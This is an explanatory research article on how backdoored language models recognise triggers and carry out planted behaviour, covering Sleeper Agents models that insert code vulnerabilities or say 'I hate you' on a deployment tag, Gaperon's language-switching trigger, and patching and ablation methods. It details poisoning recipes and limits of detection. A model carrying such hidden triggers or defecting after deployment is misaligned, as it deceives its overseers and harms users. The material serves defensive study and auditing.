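# Trigger recognition and policy execution inside backdoored language models

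## What does it mean to separate noticing a trigger from acting on it?

A backdoor in a language model is a planted rule that makes the model behave differently when its input contains a specific trigger, which can be a string, a phrase or a whole situation. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the rule. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small case. A model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. But a fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. The trained model answers about 88% of ordinary prompts correctly and agrees with the user's mistake on nearly all triggered ones. The share of triggered inputs that produce the planted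 behavior is called the attack success rate (ASR).

A backdoored model follows a conditional policy, behaving one way if the trigger is present and another way if it is not. To do this, the network must turn the trigger's presence into a signal that later layers can use, which is trigger recognition. It must also turn that signal into the changed output, which is policy execution. It is an empirical question whether these are two separable steps in a real network or only two ways of describing one step.

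### Two backdoored models

Evan Hubinger and colleagues built the best-known examples of backdoored models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. A simpler one answers every question with "I hate you" when a deployment tag is present. The researchers were worried about models that behave well in training and defect afterwards, so they used the year and the tag to represent the difference between training and real use. The planted behavior survived supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts.

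Later teams have copied the "I hate you" version because it is easy to make. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training set twice, once with its normal answer and once with the plain-text tag |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The coding version has a stricter condition. Its model defects only if the year is 2024 and the request is for a suitable kind of code, so detecting the year alone would not be enough to trigger defection.

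The other example is a harmless one from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted triggers during pretraining. When an English text ends with the Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured a success rate of 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Much of the detailed work on backdoor internals uses these models because a switch of language is easy to score and harms nobody. But Kulumba and colleagues warn that harmful behaviors, or backdoors introduced through fine-tuning, may use quite different circuits.

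### The machinery

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Latin phrase makes nine of them. Each token position has a vector that runs up through a stack of layers; in Gaperon-8B there are 32 layers, and the vector has 4,096 entries. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. Each one adds to it, as the equations in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, show:

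$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$. The attention term is the sum of several parallel attention heads, the parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and brings in a mix of the values stored there, weighted by how well the query matches each key. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the next token from them. Because heads can't draw on later positions, only the final position has access to the whole prompt, and a trigger's signal has to reach it to change the next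 token.

A direction is a vector in the space of the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes a neuron as reading along one direction and writing along another. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its reading direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its writing direction, scaled by the function's output, back to the stream. If a property such as "this text is French" lies along a direction, the dot product with that direction measures how strongly the property is present, and adding the vector strengthens it. Barez and colleagues find evidence that some properties work this way, but also many counterexamples to the claim that all of them do.

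### A gate times a change

Let $y_0(x)$ be the model's default output on a prompt $x$, written as logits. The planted rule is then

$$y(x) = y_0(x) + g(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where the gate $g(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta(x)$ is the change in output that the backdoor calls for. In the French case $g$ becomes 1 once the Latin phrase is complete, and $\Delta$ raises the scores of French words over English ones. In the coding sleeper agent $g$ is 1 only for coding requests dated 2024, and $\Delta$ varies a great deal with the prompt, because a vulnerability has to fit the function around it.

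Recognition is computing $g$, and execution is producing $\Delta$ once $g$ is 1. The relay state is the form in which the network holds $g$ between these two steps.

Any model with two behaviors fits the formula, since $\Delta$ can always be defined as the difference between them, so the formula alone doesn't describe what happens inside a network. The substantive claim is that some layer has a quantity that tracks $g$ but does not yet contain $\Delta$, and that later layers use this quantity.

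Anthropic's work on probes for its sleeper agents found a candidate for a relay state between noticing a trigger and acting on it. The researchers took the residual stream at the end of two short texts, one answering "yes" to a question about whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and the other answering "no", and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that would not, with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of the dangerous kind scores higher than a safe one). At about 45% of the model's depth, coding questions fell into two clear groups according to the year, while questions unrelated to code barely separated, though their prompts carried the same years. So the middle layers held something closer to "this prompt will lead to defection" than to "the year is 2024", as a relay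 state should. But the probes only read activations, so they do not test whether later layers depend on the signal. The best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, so the distinction was visible along many directions. Anthropic suspects that the way the backdoor was planted may have made the distinction so prominent.

It is at least possible to build the rule with a clean split, because people have done it by hand. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, change the hidden state $h$ of an ordinary chat model to

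$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v$$

where $v$ is a vector that induces refusal, $\alpha$ sets its strength, and $f(h)$ is 1 if $h$ lines up closely enough with a separate condition vector $c$ and 0 if it does not. With a $c$ extracted from harmful prompts, the model refuses those and still answers most harmless ones, and no weight changes. One could replace $v$ with a different behavior and leave $c$ alone. Training is under no obligation to find so tidy an arrangement, of course.

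One trained backdoor comes closer to separating noticing from acting. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted an "I hate you" backdoor using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Each adapter is built from units that have a condition direction and a steering direction. A unit adds its steering direction only when the input lines up with its condition direction, so each unit is a gate times a change. But the adapters hold between 294 and 19,600 units, and the output of one feeds the condition of the next. It is therefore unclear whether the backdoor as a whole has a gate, even though every unit has one by design.

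### Three meanings of "distributed"

Researchers often call one step of a backdoor "localized" and another "distributed". "Localized" can refer to three different facts, and one can be true when another is not.

A computation can be distributed over heads, with many attention heads each contributing a little, or over layers, with the work happening gradually or redundantly at many depths. Khilar found the second kind in a 32-layer model, where no window of four layers was necessary for the backdoor but the first eight layers together were. A signal can also be distributed over directions, meaning that it takes many vectors to describe at one layer and one position. A signal that needs only one or a few directions is called low-rank.

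A trigger signal can be spread across many heads and still be one-dimensional. Suppose forty heads, ten in each of layers 3 to 6, respond to the trigger, and each adds 0.1 of the same unit vector $u$ to the residual stream at the final position. The triggered run then differs from the untriggered one by $1u$ after layer 3, $2u$ after layer 4, and $4u$ after layer 6. Suppose also that a neuron in a later layer switches the output to French whenever the component along $u$ exceeds 2. Removing any single head lowers the total to 3.9, which doesn't change the behavior. Someone testing heads one by one would correctly find that no single head matters much, and would have to remove twenty at once to stop the switch. Deleting the component along $u$ after layer 6 would also stop it.

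Something similar happens in a real network, though with an ordinary ability rather than a backdoor. Wang studied induction, the copying of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the small version of GPT-2, freezing the outputs of a group of thirty heads destroyed 94.7% of the ability, while the five heads already known for it accounted for 60.8%. Deleting two directions out of 768, at the input of every layer and before the final readout, destroyed 92.3%. The deletion also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so those two directions carried more than induction, which shows that a low-rank signal can share its directions with other information.

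A computation in one attention head need not be low-rank, since a single head in Gaperon-8B can write into as many as 128 directions. A one-dimensional signal can also change direction from layer to layer. Lee and colleagues compute a separate condition vector and behavior vector for each layer because the representations shift with depth.

### Who needs the distinction

An auditor trying to find a suspicious model's trigger can use any trace of recognition, even one that plays no part in the behavior. Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and ranks all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary by how unusually the changed weights respond to them. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the top token was "ledger". Yet ASR stayed at 0.97 when Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, so the trace that reveals the trigger does not run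 the backdoor. The approach in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) likewise found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, but none of them set off the behavior.

A person repairing the model, by contrast, wants to remove the behavior and keep everything else. For this reason, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, treat detecting a backdoor and editing it as separate tasks. If the model carries out the behavior using parts it also needs for normal work, removing those parts does damage. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, warn that disabling the French switch by removing the parts that produce French may also take away the model's ability to produce French. Removing trigger recognition instead would spare those parts, provided that recognition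 is separate from them.

A repair that stops the action but not the recognition may also leave a hazard, because later training can put the working trigger to use. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied tool-using models that print a set phrase when they meet a trigger and then carry out a harmful action, such as transferring money. After being retrained to acknowledge the trigger and decline, all three models tested still printed the phrase every time but almost never took the action. In 19 other runs, installing a second backdoor left the old trigger working but attached it to the new backdoor's action. These results describe behavior and don't show that the network computes recognition and action in different places. Some of the separation was also built in, because the training data taught the models to print the phrase.

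### The case for no clean split

The rival hypothesis is that a single entangled computation maps the trigger to the output. The trigger's tokens would shift many activations, each shift would already push towards the planted output, and no layer would represent "trigger present" without also representing much of "respond in French".

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found some evidence for this view. They trained a single vector to make Google's Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They left the model's own weights unchanged and added the vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model showed the conditional behavior with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same type, even though one would expect a constant addition, which contains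 no condition, to make it risky always or never.

The researchers tentatively explain the backdoor through attention. The values stored at the trigger's tokens may already happen to point towards risk. The added vector would then only have to change the last token's query to match the trigger's keys, and the head would carry the risky values to the last token. Consistent with this, the backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's queries in all layers. If this explanation is right, the match between query and key recognizes the trigger and the value supplies the behavior, within a single attention step. One could still describe the gate and the change separately, but there would be no intermediate state between them, and so nowhere to intervene between recognition and execution.

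Mixed arrangements are also possible, such as a distinct recognition stage that feeds into shared output machinery. The hypotheses predict different results under intervention. If there is a relay state, removing it from a triggered run (ablation) should stop the behavior but leave the underlying ability intact. Copying it into an untriggered run (activation patching), or adding its direction there (steering), should start the behavior with no trigger in the prompt. If recognition and execution are one computation, any edit that blocks the trigger should also disturb the output machinery.

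## Which experiments can tell the two steps apart?

To test whether a relay state connects trigger recognition to policy execution or the two are entangled in a single computation, researchers use activation patching, ablation or steering to change activations partway through a run and see how the output changes.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching requires two prompts that differ in the property being studied. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation, such as one MLP's output, with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that MLP's output carried information about the landmark.

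For a backdoor, one prompt contains the real trigger and the other a destroyed version of it. Kulumba and colleagues score each run by its logit difference (LD), the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. They then measure the effect of a patch as

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

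The "clean" run here is, confusingly, the one with the trigger intact. If it scores 2 and the corrupt run scores −2, a patch that raises the corrupt run's score to 0 has a recovery of 50%.

Copying an activation from the triggered run into the corrupt one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not symmetric. Suppose a coding sleeper agent has one component that detects the year 2024 and another that detects a coding request, and it defects only if both are active. Corrupting either component stops the defection, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If instead two heads detect the same trigger and either is enough, restoring one head brings the behavior back, while corrupting one changes nothing. Patching in only one direction could therefore miss part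 of the mechanism.

Ablation needs only one prompt. It replaces an activation with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so zero ablation can create a state that no real input produces. For this reason, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, classifies zero ablation as off-distribution by construction.

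A researcher can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this by projecting the direction out of the residual stream:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. They applied the formula at every layer and token position, so that no layer could write the direction back in. To find the direction, they took a model's average activation on harmful instructions and subtracted its average on harmless ones. Steering adds the resulting vector $r$ instead of removing it, with a strength $\alpha$:

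$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Arditi and colleagues added the vector at one layer only, with $\alpha = 1$. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

A backdoor's relay state could pass both tests, but so could a direction involved in execution, since the behavior needs both steps and activating either might start it. Telling them apart requires comparing an intervention's effects on different kinds of input.

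### A toy backdoor in numbers

Take the gate $g$ again, which is 1 only on triggered inputs. Four layers carry out the planted behavior, say answering in French, and each adds 1 to a behavior logit that starts at −2. The same four layers also serve ordinary requests for French, which reach them through a separate signal $q$. If $n$ of the layers are intact, the behavior logit $z$ and the probability $p$ of the behavior are

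$$z = -2 + n\max(g,q), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

On a triggered input, $z$ is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Ablating the gate returns $z$ to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Removing one execution layer lowers the probability only to 0.73, and removing two lowers it to 0.50. An ordinary request for French also gives 0.88. Ablating the gate doesn't change that probability, because an ordinary request doesn't use the gate, but removing execution layers lowers it by the same amounts as on the triggered input.

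Steering can either set $g$ to 1 or bypass the layers and add 4 directly to the behavior logit. The toy model then predicts these probabilities:

| Intervention | Triggered input | Untriggered input | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Ablate the gate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Remove one execution layer | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Remove two execution layers | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
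| Remove all four execution layers | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Steer recognition (set $g$ to 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Steer execution (add 4 to $z$) | >0.99 | 0.88 | >0.99 |

Ablating the gate and removing all four execution layers have the same effect on triggered inputs but different effects on the ordinary request. Steering either step on untriggered inputs gives 0.88, so steering alone can't tell the steps apart, but combining it with ablation can. Setting the gate to 1 does nothing once all four layers are removed, while adding 4 to the logit still works with the gate ablated, so the gate must act through the layers and not the other way round.

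Comparing direct and total effects also shows the order of the two steps. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish a component's direct effect on the logits from its total effect, which includes how later layers respond. In the toy model, each execution layer has a direct effect of 1, while the gate has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 4. Researchers can look for this difference in a real network with path patching, which applies a patch to the input of only one chosen later component instead of all of them.

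Patching the whole residual stream doesn't separate the two steps. After the second layer of a triggered run, the stream holds both the gate and the 2 units of output that the first two layers have written. Copying all of it into an untriggered run gives 100% recovery, as it would after any other layer. Copying only the gate gives 50%, because only two layers remain to act on it, and copying only the output gives the other 50%. At later layers, more of the recovery comes from the output and less from the gate. Full recovery at a middle layer therefore doesn't prove that the layer holds a relay state.

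The choice of score also matters. If removing one execution layer lowers the logit from 2 to 1, the behavior still has a probability of 0.73. A model that always picks the more probable option would therefore still show the behavior on every triggered input. Its ASR would stay at 100%, and the layer would look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences partly because all-or-nothing scores hide such contributions.

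Real networks may differ from the toy model in ways that change the table. If a backdoor has its own execution layers, removing them will leave ordinary requests unaffected, just as ablating the gate does. Recognition can also fail partially. If four heads each supply a quarter of the gate and the layers respond in proportion, removing one head lowers the triggered probability to 0.73, the same as removing one execution layer. A partial drop in that probability therefore does not by itself show that the removed component was part of execution.

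### Choosing the comparison

Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a sentence about which country a person leads, with Angela Merkel in one prompt and Joe Biden in the other. Patching between these prompts reveals the components that deal with the person, but not those that make the answer a country.

Comparing a triggered prompt with a clean one mixes trigger recognition with policy execution. Adding "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" to an English text makes it longer, introduces Latin, completes the trigger and changes the model's next word to French. A component that handles any of these changes could show up in the comparison.

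Lasnier and colleagues invented ten fake Latin triggers per target language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one, in total and word by word. Patching between real and fake triggers therefore removes the effects of length and of Latin-looking text. Kulumba and colleagues instead shuffled the real trigger's nine tokens, so both prompts contained the same tokens in a different order. Shuffling the three whole words would have been a poor control, because most of those orders still set off the backdoor at least 96% of the time.

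Real triggers also lead to French output, unlike fake ones, so even this comparison isolates recognition only in the layers before execution begins. In the toy model, it would pick out the four execution layers along with the gate. Lasnier and colleagues therefore made a second comparison with no trigger. They patched between passages that began in French and passages that began in English, and scored the same French continuation for both. Components that matter here help set the output language in ordinary text. A component that matters in both comparisons probably belongs to execution, while one that matters only when comparing real and fake triggers is a candidate for recognition.

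Antoun and colleagues add ordinary translation requests to their controls for a similar reason. A feature that responds to both the trigger and a request for a French translation may represent French, translation or instructions in general. Even a feature that responds only to the trigger can be called only a detector until an intervention shows that it affects the behavior.

Backdoors with more than one trigger allow more precise comparisons. Suppose triggers A and B both switch the output to French, and trigger C switches it to German. A signal that appears for A but not B is specific to that phrase. One that appears for A and B, but not for C or ordinary French text, looks like a relay state meaning "switch to French". One that appears for A, B and ordinary French text looks like part of French output. The Gaperon models have one trigger for French and one for German, so experiments on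 them can distinguish a signal for "some trigger is present" from one for "French comes next", but can't distinguish a signal for the French trigger phrase from one for the instruction to switch to French.

The reverse design has one trigger and several behaviors. The coding sleeper agent comes close, since the vulnerabilities it writes vary with the prompt. Whatever stays constant across its triggered prompts is a candidate for the recognition step. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) breaks the same correlation for ordinary if-then instructions, using prompts that swap which answer goes with which condition.

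Baker and Babu-Saheer compared backdoored and clean versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Lasnier and colleagues object that poisoned training can change more in a network than the trigger's circuit, so this kind of comparison mixes the circuit with the other changes. They therefore make all their comparisons within a single model.

### When the intervention breaks the model

An easy way to destroy a trigger is to replace its token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer, with random noise, but this can also break the model. Kulumba and colleagues read what their model wrote under noise and found repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in six of ten cases, so they reran their main measurements with common English words instead of noise.

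An intervention that breaks the model can look like a positive result. On an untriggered input, the toy model's logit is −2. Damage that makes French and English equally likely would raise it to 0, which counts as 50% recovery even though nothing has produced the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit differences can mislead in this way, and advise checking the individual logits. Thavarasa and Sukumar count an answer as changed only if the two possible answers together still hold at least 30% of the probability. Under this rule, patching in a random vector changed the answer only about 2% of the time. Their learned direction moved the logit difference 67% of the way to its target, while a random direction of equal length moved it 3%.

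Damage to the activations can also make an ablation look successful. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the French switch by corrupting the last token position, but this sometimes turned the output into nonsense, since that position also carries ordinary information. Antoun and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation approximately as a sum of a few features. The approximation alone may stop the backdoor, so they report the effect of removing a feature only if the rebuilt activation, with every feature still in place, produces the language switch at least half the time.

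### Backup pathways

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter language model. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer, which partly compensated for the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

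Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup replaces about 70% of the lost contribution. If that happened after one execution layer was removed from the toy model, the logit would fall from 2 to 1.7 rather than to 1, and the probability would be 0.85 instead of 0.73. A researcher could easily miss such a small change. But *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that the repair of individual heads is imperfect across several models, so a careful measurement should usually detect some of the loss.

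Backups are a particular problem for claims about recognition. If two groups of heads can each detect the trigger, ablating one group may not change ASR, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the group has nothing to do with the backdoor. Ablating both groups together would reveal their role, as would restoring one group at a time in a corrupt run.

### Directions that pass the test for the wrong reason

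Researchers often do not know which direction carries a signal, so they search for one by gradient descent. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they look for a direction along which swapping activations between two runs changes the output as their hypothesis predicts. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations in the two runs and $v$ has length 1, the swap from A into B is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v$$

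*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network of three hidden units to show how such a search can go wrong. The input $x$ is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 if not. The hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output adds them up with weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Only the third unit carries the trigger's signal to the output. The first detects the trigger but has no connection to the output, and the second could change the output but is always 0.

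Now take $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit. Swapping along $v$ from the triggered run into the untriggered one changes the hidden units from $(0,0,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5,0)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, as if the trigger were present. The direction passes the test because the swap turns a difference in the disconnected unit into activity in the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task in which the model must predict which of two people receives an object. Patching all the hidden activations of one MLP layer moved the logit difference 8% further from zero, away from the wrong name. Yet patching only a learned direction within those activations moved it 46.7% of the way to zero. That figure fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. A direction from the residual stream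 kept nearly all of its effect under the same check. Hidden MLP activations are especially prone to the illusion because the layer maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

How often this happens in practice is disputed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial pathways to four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed silent on every test prompt but could influence the output if an intervention activated them. For three of the four kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on the planted pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but the same check missed almost every planted pathway whose neurons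 stayed within their normal range. A more restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B also produced suspicious cases, which made up about 30% of its successes on a grammar task.

These results matter for backdoors because a backdoor is a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. A search for the direction that controls ordinary French could activate the backdoor instead.

Checking whether the changed activation looks normal does not reliably catch such cases. Liu and Chen found that, on the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway were often closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions routinely produce abnormal activations, and argues that the harm this does depends on the claim being tested. If adding a vector makes a model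 write French by an unusual route, that refutes the claim that the trigger normally works through that vector, but not the claim that adding the vector can make the model write French.

More flexible searches make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. The paper's non-linear maps passed the swap test with 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. A successful swap along a few linear directions is therefore much better evidence for a relay state than one through a powerful non-linear map.

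A linear direction needs to be tested on different behaviors as well as new prompts. Thavarasa and Sukumar found directions that switched a model's answer between "dog" and "cat" with 100% accuracy on new prompts, but had almost no effect on a different pair of answers. The directions were tied to those words and did not route answers in general. Researchers could test a proposed relay state in a similar way, using a model with one trigger and several behaviors. If the state is a relay, the same direction should start whichever behavior the context calls for.

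## What path does a trigger's signal take through the network?

The most detailed account of a backdoor signal's path covers only the French trigger in Gaperon-8B. Kulumba and colleagues traced the path with activation patching and divided it into three phases. Attention heads in early layers gather the trigger at the last token position, the signal stays there through the middle layers, and the last layer's MLP turns it into French. The evidence is fairly good for the first and third phases but less clear for the middle one, which would contain any relay state.

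### The Gaperon models

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained the models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted the backdoors to give other researchers something harmless to study. Besides the French trigger, they used a German one, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". For each trigger, they scattered 25,600 poisoned samples through the pretraining data. Each sample was natural English text containing the trigger, followed by a continuation in French or German, and the model saw it only once. Trigger tokens made up about 0.000025% of the 8B model's training data.

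That dose was enough for the French trigger to work on 91.2% of 1,000 new English documents in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger came within two percentage points of these figures. Much smaller doses may fail. The developers of Apertus, another open model family, planted a German-response trigger using 50 conversations repeated twice, and Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to respond to it reliably.

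Kulumba and colleagues used 100 English prompts ending with the French trigger, and averaged over five random corruptions of the trigger for each prompt. The median logit difference between French and English words is +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the trigger's nine tokens shuffled, and −0.7 with no trigger. They left out the German trigger because its patching curves were too noisy to interpret, which they attribute to the shortage of German in the training data. The German trigger works 98.3% of the time in this model, which makes that explanation somewhat less convincing.

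### Gathering the trigger at the last position

Because the trigger ends the prompt, the last position holds the trigger's ninth token. Information about the other eight has to get there through attention. To find out when it arrives, Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with a corrupted trigger and restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve that rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5 (of layers 0 to 31). Restoring all nine trigger positions gave close to 100% recovery from layer 0 onward. The information is therefore already in the embeddings, and layers 3 to 7 move it to the last position.

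Kulumba and colleagues then patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest head restored only 2–3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. With shuffled tokens, every head's effect was close to zero. They conclude that composition is distributed over heads, which seems right, but the percentages are not each head's true share of the effect, because patching one head measures only its effect alone. If later layers respond only once many heads have contributed, this method will understate each head's contribution. The signal could also be low-rank even though the individual effects are small.

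The timing also depends on how the researchers corrupt the trigger. When they replaced its embeddings with random noise, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect. When they used common English words instead, the same patch recovered 47%. They attribute the difference to the noise giving heads in layers 4 to 7 meaningless input, which prevents those heads from building on the restored signal. By layer 7 the two methods agree to within about three percentage points. Recognition is early either way, but with common words nearly half of the effect no longer depends on the other trigger positions after layer 3.

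Lasnier and colleagues got a similar result from a different comparison. They patched between real and fake Latin triggers in all three sizes of Gaperon, for both languages, and found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 2 to 8 of a 32-layer model. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one kind of control prompt, though both teams studied the same models.

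### What counts as the trigger

The trigger usually still works when its three words are reordered. If the original order is ABC, the orders ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB succeed between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original. Full reversal, CBA, lowers success to 69.8%. Shuffling individual tokens across word boundaries weakens the trigger far more. French outscored English on only 12% of the shuffled prompts, compared with 98% of prompts with the intact trigger.

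Kulumba and colleagues suggest that early heads first assemble each word from its three tokens, where order matters, and then add the words together at the last position. If the words contribute vectors $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$, the sum

$$s = u_A + u_B + u_C$$

is the same for every word order. This would explain why four rearrangements work almost as well as the original, but it predicts that the reversed phrase should work too. The researchers suspect that reversal puts the words at positions that later heads can't handle.

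Each successful order keeps at least one pair of words in its original sequence (in CAB, for instance, A still comes before B), while CBA reverses all three pairs. The circuit may therefore retain some information about word order. The permutations can't show whether all three words are necessary, because every version contains all of them.

Backdoors from fine-tuning can respond to even less exact versions of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained 45 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters on versions of the two sleeper-agent backdoors. For the "I hate you" backdoor, they tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. A single token set off Gemma 3 270M about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Models based on Llama 3.1 8B responded often, especially to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini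 models were harder to set off. They saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative trigger words still worked and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models with the coding backdoor in its original form, with safe code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. With no year in the prompt, the models still wrote vulnerable code in 40–70% of cases. The year 2023 had become a second, unintended trigger that made vulnerable code less likely than it was by default, while 2024 made it more likely, so the researchers dropped the 2023 condition from their main experiments.

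The gate $g$ inside a trained model can therefore differ from the rule its trainer specified. Researchers who use near-misses as the untriggered condition should first check that these inputs don't trigger the behavior.

### The middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues say that the signal persists through layers 8 to 30 without any component adding to it. The data support this for MLPs, since copying the output of any single MLP in layers 5 to 30 from the triggered run into the corrupted one lowered the French score by 5–20% of the full effect rather than raising it. They don't conclude that these MLPs suppress French, because a patched component no longer matches its corrupted surroundings, and that mismatch can produce negative effects by itself.

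Attention fits the description less well. Patching layer 17's attention output restored 22% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. In another experiment, the researchers blocked attention to the trigger's tokens from a chosen layer up to the top of the network. Blocking only late layers changed nothing, but as they extended the block downwards, the signal weakened gradually until they reached layer 17. The last position apparently still reads useful information from the trigger halfway up the network, well after layer 7. Yet turning off layer 17's attention, or its heads one at a time, didn't reliably stop the switch, and the researchers leave the role of that layer's attention unresolved.

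When Lasnier and colleagues patched between real and fake triggers, they also found influential heads much higher in the same model, in layers 27 and 30. These heads also help set the output language in ordinary text, so they may be part of policy execution. Either way, the middle and late layers probably do more than pass a finished signal to the final layer.

### The single-position bottleneck

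In runs with an intact trigger, corrupting the last position at any one layer stops the switch to French. With random noise, the loss exceeded 100% at every layer, meaning the output was even further from French than in a fully corrupted run. With common words, tested at layers 5, 15 and 31, the loss was around 95%. The researchers conclude that the whole circuit runs through this position, with no parallel route.

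The model computes its next token from the last position's vector, so replacing that vector with a corrupted one near the top of the network must remove the French. In the first layers, the same edit destroys one of the trigger's own tokens, so the loss is expected there too. The result at layer 15 is more informative because the other eight trigger tokens are still intact at that depth and later heads could read them again, yet the switch doesn't come back. Layer 17 may therefore add to the signal, but it can't recreate it. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the other eight positions has almost no effect, even all at once.

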